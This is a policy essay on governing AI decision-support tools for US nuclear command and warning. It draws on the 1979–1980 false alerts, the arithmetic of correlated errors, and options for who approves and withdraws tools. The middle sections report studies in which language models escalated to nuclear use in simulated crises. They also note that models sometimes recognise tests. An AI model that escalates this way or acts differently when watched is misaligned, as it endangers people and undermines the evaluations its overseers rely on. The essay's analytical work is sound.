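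*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes the displays at the four command posts that watched for missiles at the time: NORAD's in Colorado, Strategic Air Command's in Nebraska, the Pentagon's, and a reserve post in Maryland. Infrared satellites and a coastal radar sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to all four posts. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three, so they had two displays to compare. The remaining sensors sent their data only to NORAD.

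Staff at the posts were accustomed to doubtful signals. Between January 1979 and June 1980 they held 147 conferences about detections that might have threatened North America. Four alarms went to the next level, which brings in the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and none went to the level that brings in the President.

On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display during a test. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the same attack appeared simultaneously at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, without the President aboard. Press reports blamed a wrongly loaded tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Comparing the screens would not have revealed the error, because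 they all showed the same false attack.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarm of 3 June 1980 by putting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have reported zero missiles. At about 2:26 a.m. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch, and ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. SAC's display cleared and then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's display then began to show submarine-launched ones.

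Officers at the posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong. The direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the posts were receiving different numbers. The last two clues appeared only because the fault was crude. If the chip had sent every post the same believable attack data, only the direct feeds would have contradicted it.

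A direct report from other sensors may also have kept a false alarm from reaching President Carter. In Robert Gates's account, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president when an aide reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates the incident to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

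Disagreement between the displays also caused problems. Hart and Goldwater describe "an air of confusion" after the posts had concluded that the data were false. The two wondered whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed false data. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

The senators were sure that the June alarms had not brought the country close to nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces "came uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be right, because crews can start a bomber's engines too early without coming close to an attack. But the National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan's argument that the same faults could have had worse results if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. I find that persuasive,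 because officers who already expect an attack have less reason to doubt a screen that shows one.

### Common standards without a common tool

Making everyone use the same equipment had already caused trouble. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs decided that NORAD must use the military's standard command computers. The GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) found that these computers lacked the capacity for missile warning, so NORAD had to put off 49 requirements. NORAD was also spending nearly $3 million a year making the standard software work fast enough. GAO recommended freeing NORAD from the standard computers while keeping its systems compatible with everyone else's.

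GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) reported that separate systems could also cause momentary confusion about the size of a nuclear attack, because the computers at NORAD and the other three posts processed warning data differently and could produce different assessments. The Pentagon planned to replace the computers with a standard system for all four posts.

GAO's 1981 advice would suit AI tools well. Commands can run different models and still agree on how to label a track, what a confidence score means and how to send an alert. Officers could then see whether two tools had produced different assessments of the attack or the same assessment in different terms.

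### The arithmetic of a second opinion

Suppose that each of two tools raises a false alarm in 1% of harmless events and misses 5% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both raise a false alarm in 1% of 1% of harmless events, or one in 10,000.

Their errors may not be independent. Correlation measures how far errors coincide: at 0, an error by one tool says nothing about the other, and at 1 the two always err together. If *f* is each tool's false-alarm rate and *r* is the correlation, the chance that both raise a false alarm is:

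*f*² + *r* × *f*(1 − *f*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about 0.5%, or one in 200. The second tool then only halves the false alarms, whereas an independent one would cut them to a hundredth of their original number.

Requiring both tools to agree also means missing more attacks, as it does with paired sensors. If each tool independently detects 95% of attacks, the pair would miss 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Acting on a warning from either tool instead catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

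| Rule | False alarms, independent tools | False alarms, correlation 0.5 | Missed attacks, independent tools | Missed attacks, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tool alone | 1% | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| Both must warn | 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.75% | 7.4% |
| Either is enough | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 2.6% |

Correlation makes the "both must warn" rule miss fewer attacks only because the second tool has become more like a copy of the first, so the improvement may look like more of an advantage than it is.

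Correlation between two tools reduces how much a joint warning should change an officer's mind. A warning from one of these tools is 95 times as likely during an attack as during a harmless event. A joint warning from two independent tools is about 9,000 times as likely, but one from the correlated pair is only about 180 times as likely. An officer who treated the correlated pair as independent would be far too confident in a joint warning.

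Different actions can reasonably require different levels of agreement between the tools. Starting bomber engines is easy to reverse, so a commander might do it when either tool gives a warning. Telling the President that an attack is confirmed should require both tools to agree, preferably using different kinds of sensor. In June 1980 SAC's duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After the false alarms, SAC told the officer that, under most conditions, he should compare the data SAC received directly with NORAD's before alerting them. Even a reversible precaution can be worth delaying, because other countries can see it. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the November 1979 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

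Commanders also need to decide beforehand what to do when the tools disagree. In the example where the tools fail independently, exactly one would give a warning in 9.5% of real attacks. A crew that had never practised for this would have to invent a procedure while the missiles were in flight.

Testers can partly measure the correlation by running both tools on the same 10,000 harmless events. Independent tools should produce about one joint false alarm, and tools with a correlation of 0.5 should produce about 50. Space Force crews track more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, so they could collect 10,000 in less than two months. Joint misses are much harder to measure because there has never been a large nuclear attack to test on. Peacetime results could also understate the risk of joint failure, since an enemy that corrupted a satellite feed might make both tools fail together.

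### How separate tools come to share errors

Two contractors working separately can still build tools with the same weakness. If they train their filters on the same satellite logs, both filters can learn past crews' mistakes. If they use the same simulated attacks, both filters may miss an attack that the simulation's designers did not imagine. Testing the filters on a shared set of examples won't reveal the problem if the examples contain the same mistakes.

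A shared base model can have a similar effect. A base model is a general-purpose model that a company adapts for a particular job through further training, instructions or access to documents. This changes some of the model's behaviour but leaves much of what it learned before. Two commands could buy different products without knowing that both ran on the same base model, and a faulty update to that model could then affect both. Buyers therefore need to know each tool's base model, training data and update schedule.

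Separate tools can also make the same error if they rely on the same live data. In June 1980, two tools reading NORAD's processed messages would both have shown false missiles, however good the tools were, while a tool reading the sensors directly would not have. At least one tool should therefore use data that has not passed through the same computers.

The check could also be a simple program, with no AI, that applies fixed rules to radar tracks. It would probably be less accurate than a trained model, but it would be less likely to fail for the same reasons as the AI it checks. Staggering updates would help too. If one command kept the previous version for a few weeks, a bad update could not reach every command on the same day.

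Hart and Goldwater recommended putting one commander in charge of managing the warning equipment but keeping the job of judging an attack separate from the job of responding to it. They found little formal study of the question, so the recommendation rested mainly on an intuition shared by the people they interviewed. Separating the two jobs still seems right for AI, because if one model both assessed an attack and drafted the response options, a misreading of the attack could affect every option.

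### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

General-purpose language models are the most obvious choice of shared base model for planning tools. Researchers have tested several of them on imaginary nuclear crises, and some of the results were alarming.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice until both had moved. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total.

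Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 450 meant tactical nuclear use and 1,000 meant all-out war. Testers who ran only open-ended games could therefore have approved it as a cautious adviser. However, the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

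The scoring is a more serious limit because it rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The scenarios also gave the leaders personalities, one of them dramatic and tolerant of risk. This setup encouraged escalation in ways that advising a STRATCOM planner might not, so the 95% figure is not an estimate of how often an advisory tool would recommend using nuclear weapons.

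*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler design with far more data. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 multiple-choice prompts by changing the country being advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the military, but the results do not reflect well on the models.

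In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nuclear use itself in under 2%. Both this study and Payne's tested GPT-5.2. Their percentages are not directly comparable, because this study counts answers and Payne's counts games with many turns, but the contrast suggests that the set-up of a test greatly affects its results.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and in 24% of them a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. The researchers used a setting that allows some random variation, so a buyer could probably get more consistent answers by changing it. Those answers would not necessarily be more cautious, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also the most likely to choose nuclear use.

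The average rate of nuclear threats or use also differed by the country a model was advising: it was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, since the countries have different nuclear policies. But a planner who asked a model to play an adversary could get a very different answer from one who asked it to advise Washington.

The benchmark also provides evidence on whether models from different companies give separate opinions. On escalation, 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in their patterns of answers, but no pair did on whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, because every model opposed it at least 99% of the time. Having eight suppliers therefore doesn't guarantee eight independent judgments. The agreement isn't necessarily an error, since these questions had no official right answer and most experts might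 have given the same answer.

These studies provide little evidence about missile warning because they tested whether models would escalate, not whether the models could tell a missile from reflected sunlight. Neither study compared the models with experts on the same task or measured whether a real commander would follow the advice. The results also may not apply to a finished military tool, which would have its own instructions and data, or to the newer models companies have since released.

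Similar tests could still help a buyer choose between models. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated non-nuclear crises with three older models. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per crisis, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The exact numbers are dated, but the choice of model can clearly affect how much risk a buyer accepts.

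### When a test result can mislead

A model that gives one good answer may still be unreliable. Jensen and colleagues conclude that one run cannot characterise a model, so they recommend repeating each question and shuffling the order of the options. A buyer should test a planning tool the same way, and also make small changes to each case that should not affect the answer.

Multiple-choice tests could also miss advice that a planner would receive in practice, because they allow only fixed answers. When the researchers reran a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. They tended to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them, for example by recommending diplomacy backed by pressure.

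A model may also detect that it is being tested. Language models sometimes write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. Good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of how the model would behave in use, although such statements do not prove that models change their behaviour.

This is a problem for language models that plan or advise, but not for the Space Force's false-track filter, which cannot reason about why it was sent a track. To test an advisory model, testers could use recorded operational data, give it the same instructions as in daily work and run it for months without letting anyone act on its output. A nuclear crisis would still be hard to imitate convincingly, because no daily work resembles one.

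### Approving a tool and withdrawing it

In nuclear safety reviews, the Pentagon already checks whether a weapon could detonate by accident or be used without authority. In cyber reviews, it checks whether an intruder could get into a system, and an official has to accept the remaining risk before the system operates on a military network. An AI tool could pass both kinds of review and still give bad advice, because neither focuses on how often the tool is wrong or whether it makes the same errors as another tool.

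The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a way to fill part of this gap. It recommends measuring how often a model invents false information, using data close to what it would process in service. Operators would take part in the tests while tired, distracted or under pressure, and specialists would attack the tool to find its weaknesses. Five organisations, including STRATCOM and the agency responsible for nuclear warheads, would write the framework. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would apply it.

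These are sensible tests. I would add deadlines, repeated questions and a measurement of joint errors. The proposal is weaker on what happens after approval, since it gives no office explicit power to withdraw a tool. STRATCOM would also be judging tools it wanted to use, so it would need a partner able to reject them.

Checks must continue after approval because tools and threats change. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a programme to identify, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. It would also set up a framework for deploying AI models faster. The two measures could work together if fast approval depended on prompt reporting, but faster deployment alone would leave less time to find shared errors. Congress had not finished the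 bill by early December 2026.

NORAD's experience supports the reporting plan. Before June 1980 it kept no records of false data produced by its own computers and communications equipment, so its spokesmen could only estimate that this happened two or three times a year. An AI reporting system should also cover errors that a crew caught in time, because those errors may be the only warning of a fault that another crew would miss.

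Somebody must then be able to act on the reports. After the alarm of 3 June, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration to find the fault, leaving it connected to the forces. On 6 June the false missiles appeared again, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) records that officers contained this alarm before it led to another threat assessment conference. NORAD switched to its backup computer only after this second alarm.

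The Air Force later spent $16 million on a separate test facility, mainly to keep test data from entering the live system again. AI tools need the same separation, so that testers can replay an incident, try a repair and compare versions without sending anything to a working command post.

Each tool also needs a named office with the power to withdraw it from every command and to decide when it can return. That office should receive incident reports directly and be able to act without the consent of the programme manager or the supplier. A local commander needs a more limited power to stop relying on the tool immediately, because an attack could be over before an office in Washington responds.

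The power to withdraw an AI tool is useful only if the tool is easy to remove. GAO reported in 1986 that many changes to NORAD's software took 18 to 24 months, partly because the same programs supported several jobs. If an AI tool became as closely tied to communications or displays, an office might have the authority to withdraw it but no safe way to do so. Buyers should therefore require a working replacement, such as an earlier version or a manual procedure, before they approve the tool.

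### Signs that checking has failed

Some failures will be visible before a serious false alarm. A commander or inspector should worry if:

- Two supposedly independent tools keep making the same mistakes on planted errors.
- Nobody can name each tool's base model, training data and current version.
- Officers compare two screens without knowing that both use the same processed data.
- A command cannot see what its own system is sending to the others, as NORAD could not before June 1980.
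- The tool gives different advice when someone repeats the question or changes an irrelevant detail.
- Crews almost never overrule the tool, even in exercises where testers have made it wrong.
- A heavily used tool produces no incident reports for months.
- Crews have no agreed procedure for a disagreement, or always settle it by trusting the same tool.
- Engineers have to test repairs on the live system.
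- Nobody has recently practised working without the tool, or the office that can withdraw it has never tried.

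## Four ways to assign control of AI decision support

Someone has to hold the power to withdraw a faulty AI tool, and someone has to hold each of the other seven powers over it, such as choosing the model and approving it for use. There are four plausible ways to assign them:

- STRATCOM controls the tools it relies on.
- Each service controls its own tools, through the component command it supplies to STRATCOM.
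- A central office or a dedicated command supplies everyone.
- The services buy the tools, STRATCOM sets the requirements and rules of use, and an independent body approves and withdraws them.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for applying any of these arrangements to nuclear AI tools. The closest published proposals are about drones, digital forces and risk assessment, so most arguments for or against each arrangement have to rely on analogy.

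### STRATCOM buys and runs its own tools

A commander who must act on a tool's advice has a strong reason to want the tool to work. STRATCOM has set the requirements for NC3 since 2018 but has been unable to make the services pay for them, and by 2025 the Air Force still had not announced a replacement aircraft for Looking Glass. If STRATCOM had its own money for AI tools, it would not have to wait for a service to rank them above ships or aircraft.

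Two combatant commands already have powers of this kind. Congress gave US Special Operations Command its own staff, budget and buying authority when the command began in 1987, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). The services still supply its people and standard equipment, while the command pays for what only special operations need. For example, the Army provides a transport helicopter, and the command pays to modify it.

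Congress was more cautious with US Cyber Command, which defends military networks and attacks enemy ones. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2016 let it spend up to $75 million a year on its own purchases, and a later act gave it control of the budget for its main cyber force from fiscal year 2024. The original $75 million limit was more than 13 times the $5.4 million cost of the Space Force's false-track filter. STRATCOM could therefore buy useful software with far less money than a service needs to buy weapons.

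Special Operations Command is an imperfect comparison because its troops usually work for regional commanders, who can complain if the troops' equipment is poor. STRATCOM would be approving tools it already wanted for its own use. The joint planning staff of 1960 had a similar conflict of interest when it worked out how many weapons each target needed.

The conflict is worse for warning tools. Senators Hart and Goldwater wanted to keep the job of judging an attack separate from the job of responding to it. Under this arrangement, STRATCOM would both control software that helps NORAD judge whether an attack is under way and direct the response.

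Nobody has more to lose from a false warning than STRATCOM's commander, as a supporter could point out, but a commander with a deadline can still be too ready to believe that a tool works. The supporter's argument is stronger for planning tools, because STRATCOM's own planners would be the first to see a bad draft.

Decisions would be quick because one headquarters, STRATCOM, would make them, and Congress would know whom to question after a failure. But Space Command and the Space Force would still supply the warning data, so STRATCOM could blame them for an error caused by bad training examples. STRATCOM would also need many more engineers, and managing them could distract it from nuclear operations, as its extra missions did in the 2000s.

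If the arrangement were failing, STRATCOM might never reject a tool, or its own staff might produce the only test results. NORAD's crews might also start keeping a private list of software errors because reporting them had achieved nothing.

### Each service runs its own

The false-track filter came from a team that looked after the warning satellites, which suggests that the people closest to a system often know best what software it needs. The services also have most of the buyers, engineers and operators. The commander of Global Strike Command, who answers to both the Air Force and STRATCOM, could resolve a conflict between a software update and a nuclear exercise. Different services would probably choose different tools, which would make a shared error less likely unless the tools used the same base model.

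The problem is with tools that have to work across services. A program that plans bomber routes needs data on where and when the Navy's missiles will land, but the Air Force has little reason to pay for software that mainly improves its connection to Navy data. Looking Glass had the same kind of problem. STRATCOM could set common data standards, as GAO recommended for NORAD in 1981. This would help, but the software that has to meet those standards would still need funding.

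The Space Force runs the warning satellites, but the Congressional Research Service does not list a Space Force component at STRATCOM. Unless the Pentagon created one, the most important warning tool would belong to a service with no component there to run it through.

This arrangement would be fast when one service owned and used a tool, but slow when several shared it. Sharing would also make responsibility harder to assign. After an error in a shared picture, each service could truthfully report that its own software had worked as designed.

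Early signs of failure would include STRATCOM staff retyping one service's results into another's system and joint exercises repeatedly exposing errors that no service has reported.

### The plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is trying to create a central supplier for drones and other unmanned systems. This effort is the closest thing to a test of the third arrangement, although it began much smaller.

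In late 2025 the Pentagon set up a Defense Autonomous Warfare Group with $225 million. For fiscal year 2027 it requested $54.6 billion for the group, more than for the Marine Corps, according to The Cipher Brief's *Pentagon's Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. On 29 April 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the House Armed Services Committee that he would soon announce a "sub-unified command" for autonomous warfare (Inside Government Contracts, 2026). A sub-unified command sits below an existing combatant command.

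A few days earlier, U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) had announced a separate body with almost the same name, which belongs to the regional headquarters for Latin America.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a full combatant command. Section 917 of its defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would allow, but not require, the Pentagon to create a US Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would have its own budget line, service components, career fields and power to run operational tests (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). It would have only limited power to buy equipment (DefenseScoop, *Senate pushes DOD to create new combatant command for unmanned systems*, 2026), and a four-star general would lead it (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant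 command*, 2026).

Hegseth announced his own version, a four-star command for autonomous warfare, at the Quantico Marine base on 30 September. He argued that the military's buying system could not keep up with changes on the battlefield, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). A team called Project Agincourt would spend a year preparing the command. Its leaders would be Owen West, who had been running the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL.

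The command would be less independent than Hegseth's phrase "service-like authorities" can make it sound. Ryan (2026), in *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, quotes the project's founding memo as promising "directed manpower, budget, acquisition authorities" and dedicated careers. But the services would still provide the forces. The command would define what they jointly need and combine their contributions to support the regional commanders. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service would also set up a component.

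The Army moved first, ordering its own Futures and Autonomous Systems Command the day after Hegseth's speech. The command will put several research and modernisation organisations under a three-star general, according to MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026). When Military Times asked how the Army's command would relate to Hegseth's and how the Army would pay for the changes, a spokesman had no information to provide. Creating a central command can therefore lead to new headquarters within the services as well as one above them.

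West and Strasiser set the next deadlines in a one-page memo dated 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* gives 3 December as the publication date of what appears to be the same memo. The schedule is:

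- by 4 December, send instructions to the joint force and tell the services to create robotics careers
- by 31 December, consult Congress on the buying and service-like powers
- by 7 January 2027, send the President a choice of commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability

It is less clear than some news reports suggest how much of this needs Congress's approval. According to National Law Review, the President can create the command under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, although the Senate has to confirm a four-star commander. The independent budget and buying powers may require legislation. The November memo allows for a refusal by Congress, noting that the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". However, delegated powers are less secure than Special Operations Command's, because a later secretary could take them back without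 asking Congress.

### Doubts about the new command

The command's start-up funding is uncertain. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reported that it was supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that the bill would probably not go forward (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*). Senate appropriators have moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests into the regular defence bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, but it is unclear how much of that, if any, would go to the command.

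Support in Congress is also weak. Defense Daily reports that the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has signalled doubts. Section 917 appears only in the Senate's version of the defence policy bill, according to National Law Review, so negotiators could still drop it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control on 3 January, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). That is four days before the deadline for choosing a commander, so a Democratic Senate will probably vote on the nominee.

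The new command would also conflict with a plan to cut the combatant commands from 11 to eight, which the Pentagon considered in December 2025, according to Common Dreams. Press reports at the time described one new headquarters over the commands for Europe, Africa and the Middle East, and another for North and South America. STRATCOM would have remained separate. The senators may not like that plan either, because the Senate bill containing section 917 has a separate section on a unified command for each of six regions.

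Common Dreams also quotes critics of the Senate's proposal. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities expects the command to duplicate others' work. Justin Logan of the Cato Institute points out that Hegseth wants fewer four-star officers, and he predicts that the command would act as a "sales team" for robots. Both work for groups that generally favour a smaller American military role, so their opposition is not surprising. David Deptula of the Mitchell Institute, which weapons contractors help to fund, is on the other side of that debate, but he also thinks a central command would respond less well to the commanders who need the systems.

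The objection most relevant to AI comes from Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, who argues that unmanned systems will become part of every soldier's equipment and so do not suit central control by a single command. AI software is even more widely useful than drones. A command responsible for all of it would have a say in nearly everything the military does, which would make it hard to divide responsibility clearly.

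It is unclear whether the Autonomous Warfare Command would have any role with nuclear forces. Its approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems. The founding memo refers to supporting regional commanders, but STRATCOM is not a regional command. Published descriptions of section 917 do not mention nuclear weapons either.

The office preparing for the command is probably the best guide to the command's eventual responsibilities. Hegseth created this unmanned systems office on 29 June in a memo from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department), *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). The memo covers smaller drones, boats, submersibles, ground vehicles and defences against them, but not missiles, spacecraft or warning networks. It also lists "Unmanned Autonomy/Artificial Intelligence/Swarming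 Software". In context this almost certainly means software for unmanned systems, though someone who wanted the office to do more could read it as any kind of AI. Hegseth or his deputy can also add systems at any time. For now, the office's work is most likely to overlap with nuclear forces in protecting missile fields and bomber bases from drones.

### A central supplier for nuclear tools

The June memo illustrates how a central supplier would work. The unmanned systems office decides whether purchasing programmes can proceed, sets technical and safety standards, and can direct changes to the services' budget requests. It oversees operational testing and can stop the services from fielding any system, as far as the law allows. The deputy defence secretary settles disputes over money. The office has no authority over how commanders use their forces.

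Similar powers over AI would mean STRATCOM no longer had to persuade each service to pay. One office could also keep a complete list of the base models in use, which separate buyers might never compile. It would have more bargaining power with AI companies, and it could hire specialists whom STRATCOM and the services would otherwise compete for.

The Pentagon already has a central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. It leads a project to build AI tools for battle management with several combatant commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In 2025, the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, proposed a more ambitious version, with a Digital Command and a Digital Warfare Corps (Waterman, 2025, *Pentagon Needs a Digital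 Command as Part of New Approach to Key*). Neither the existing office nor the proposal is designed for nuclear forces.

The drawback is that a central office will tend to supply everyone with the same tool, and so with the same errors. Defence officials could require the office to maintain two models from different developers. But because the office is supposed to save time and money, it would be tempted to drop the second model, especially if the two had agreed for several years.

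The June memo creates another problem, because the unmanned systems office chooses what to build, certifies its safety and decides when it is ready for mass production. If the office promises to deliver a system quickly, it must also judge whether that promise was too optimistic. This may be a reasonable risk for cheap drones, since a bad model can fail in training and the military can buy another, but a nuclear warning tool's worst fault might not appear until a real crisis.

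A central office supplying the tools would probably buy them faster than the services do, but STRATCOM would be one customer among many and could wait a long time for a change that only it needed. The office would clearly be responsible for software defects, but responsibility would be harder to assign if the software worked as designed and a commander relied on it for the wrong job.

Failure would probably show first in STRATCOM's daily work. Its planners might receive a program designed for conventional air strikes, find that it could not handle nuclear timing rules, and quietly go back to their old methods. An outage that hit several commands at once would be a more serious sign.

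### Splitting the powers

The fourth arrangement keeps most of the 2018 division of NC3 responsibilities, in which the services buy systems and STRATCOM sets requirements. It adds rules on when crews may rely on a tool, and a body that approves and withdraws tools but does not buy or use them. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed risk framework comes closest to this arrangement, but STRATCOM would help apply that framework to tools it wanted.

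Splitting control lets each organisation do what it knows best. The Space Force understands satellite data, STRATCOM knows what its planners need, and a separate testing body has no deadline of its own. That body would need its own staff and test data. Otherwise it would only be checking the developers' paperwork, much as the crews at Minot relied on what they had heard about the missiles.

But the split adds another organisation to a system that already has too many. Welch and Harvey found at least twelve major organisations involved in the Air Force's nuclear work alone. After an AI failure, the service could say it had built what STRATCOM asked for, STRATCOM could say the testing body had approved it, and the testing body could say somebody had changed the data since the test.

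Supporters can answer that those twelve organisations often had overlapping duties, whereas a written split gives each power to only one of them. I think this answer is good in principle but weaker in practice. When the Air Force put Global Strike Command in charge of its NC3 systems, Burdette found officials who had never read the order that defined their jobs.

Approval would be slowest under this arrangement. If a developer released an update every month and each review took two months, crews would stay about two versions behind. The body could review minor changes within days, but somebody would have to decide what counts as minor, and small changes to a machine-learning model can have unexpected effects.

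The Pentagon's operational testing office is the obvious candidate for the independent body. It would have to grow, yet it faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A body with too few testers could approve everything or let a long queue form. Commanders would then ask for waivers, and a rising number of waivers would be a clear sign the arrangement was failing.

### Three tools under each arrangement

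The following example is hypothetical, and no government has adopted any of the allocations it describes. It involves three tools: a sorter that classifies tracks from the warning satellites, an assistant that drafts bomber plans, and a detector that looks for intruders in the NC3 network.

| Tool | Owning service | Using command | Current data supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning-data sorter | Space Force | NORAD | Space Command, from Space Force sensors |
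| Bomber planning assistant | Air Force, through Global Strike Command | STRATCOM | STRATCOM for targets, Air Force for aircraft |
| Network intrusion detector | Each service, for its own networks | Cyber Command | The owner of each network |

The next table assigns all eight powers. "Test office" means the independent body.

| Power | STRATCOM control | Service control | Central supplier | Split powers |
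|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the requirement | STRATCOM | Owning service | Central office | STRATCOM |
| Supplying data | Current supplier | Current supplier | Current supplier | Current supplier |
| Choosing the model | STRATCOM | Owning service | Central office | Owning service |
| Approving it for use | STRATCOM | Owning service | Central office | Test office |
| Updating it | STRATCOM | Owning service | Central office | Owning service |
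| Deciding when operators may rely on it | STRATCOM | Owning service | Using command | STRATCOM |
| Switching it off | STRATCOM | Owning service | Central office, through the using command | Test office, through STRATCOM |
| Answering for its errors | STRATCOM | Owning service | Central office for faults, using command for misuse | Owning service for faults, test office for approval, STRATCOM for the rules of use |

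None of the arrangements changes who supplies the data, because reassigning control of a tool does not reassign control of the satellites, aircraft or networks behind it. Whoever controls the tool therefore needs an agreement with the data supplier that includes advance notice of any change to a sensor or record format.

For the bomber assistant, the choice between STRATCOM control and service control mainly affects who pays. The same officer runs Global Strike Command and STRATCOM's air component, so much of the daily work would go through Barksdale in either case.

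STRATCOM control, service control and a split all have the same flaw when applied to the warning sorter: NORAD would use the sorter to judge an attack but could not decide how far to trust it. Canada, NORAD's other member, might also reasonably object to a purely American organisation setting the rules. A better split would let NORAD set the rules of use for warning tools and leave STRATCOM to set those for planning tools.

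Service control works least well for the intrusion detector. Separate detectors would be less likely to share a fault, but an intruder who moved from an Air Force network to a Navy one might look harmless on each. Cyber Command would need to see the results from every network, no matter who bought the software.

### A faulty update during an alert

Suppose American forces are on alert in a crisis. A ground radar tracks a missile that the satellite display does not show. The warning crew opens the raw satellite data and finds the launch. The sorter had hidden it because of an update that every warning site had installed the day before. The missile falls into the sea, but another could follow.

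This scenario is also hypothetical. It assumes that no crew may decide alone to switch off the sorter, and that one order can reach all the sites at once. A handover happens each time one organisation passes a report or an order to another.

| Arrangement | Route | Handovers |
|---|---|---|
| STRATCOM control | Crew → STRATCOM → all sites | 2 |
| Service control | Crew → Space Force software office → all sites | 2 |
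| Central supplier | Crew → central office → NORAD → all sites | 3 |
| Split powers | Crew → Space Force software office → test office → STRATCOM → all sites | 4 |

The central supplier needs an extra step because, like the unmanned systems office, it has no authority over operations, so NORAD has to order its crews to work without the sorter. The split needs four steps because the Space Force reports the fault, the test office withdraws the tool and STRATCOM changes the rules of use.

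At half a minute per handover, the quickest routes take one minute and the slowest takes two. In the 12-minute submarine attack described earlier, the President would have only two minutes to decide. The real delay would probably be longer, because people at each stop would ask questions and a test office in Washington might have nobody on duty at night.

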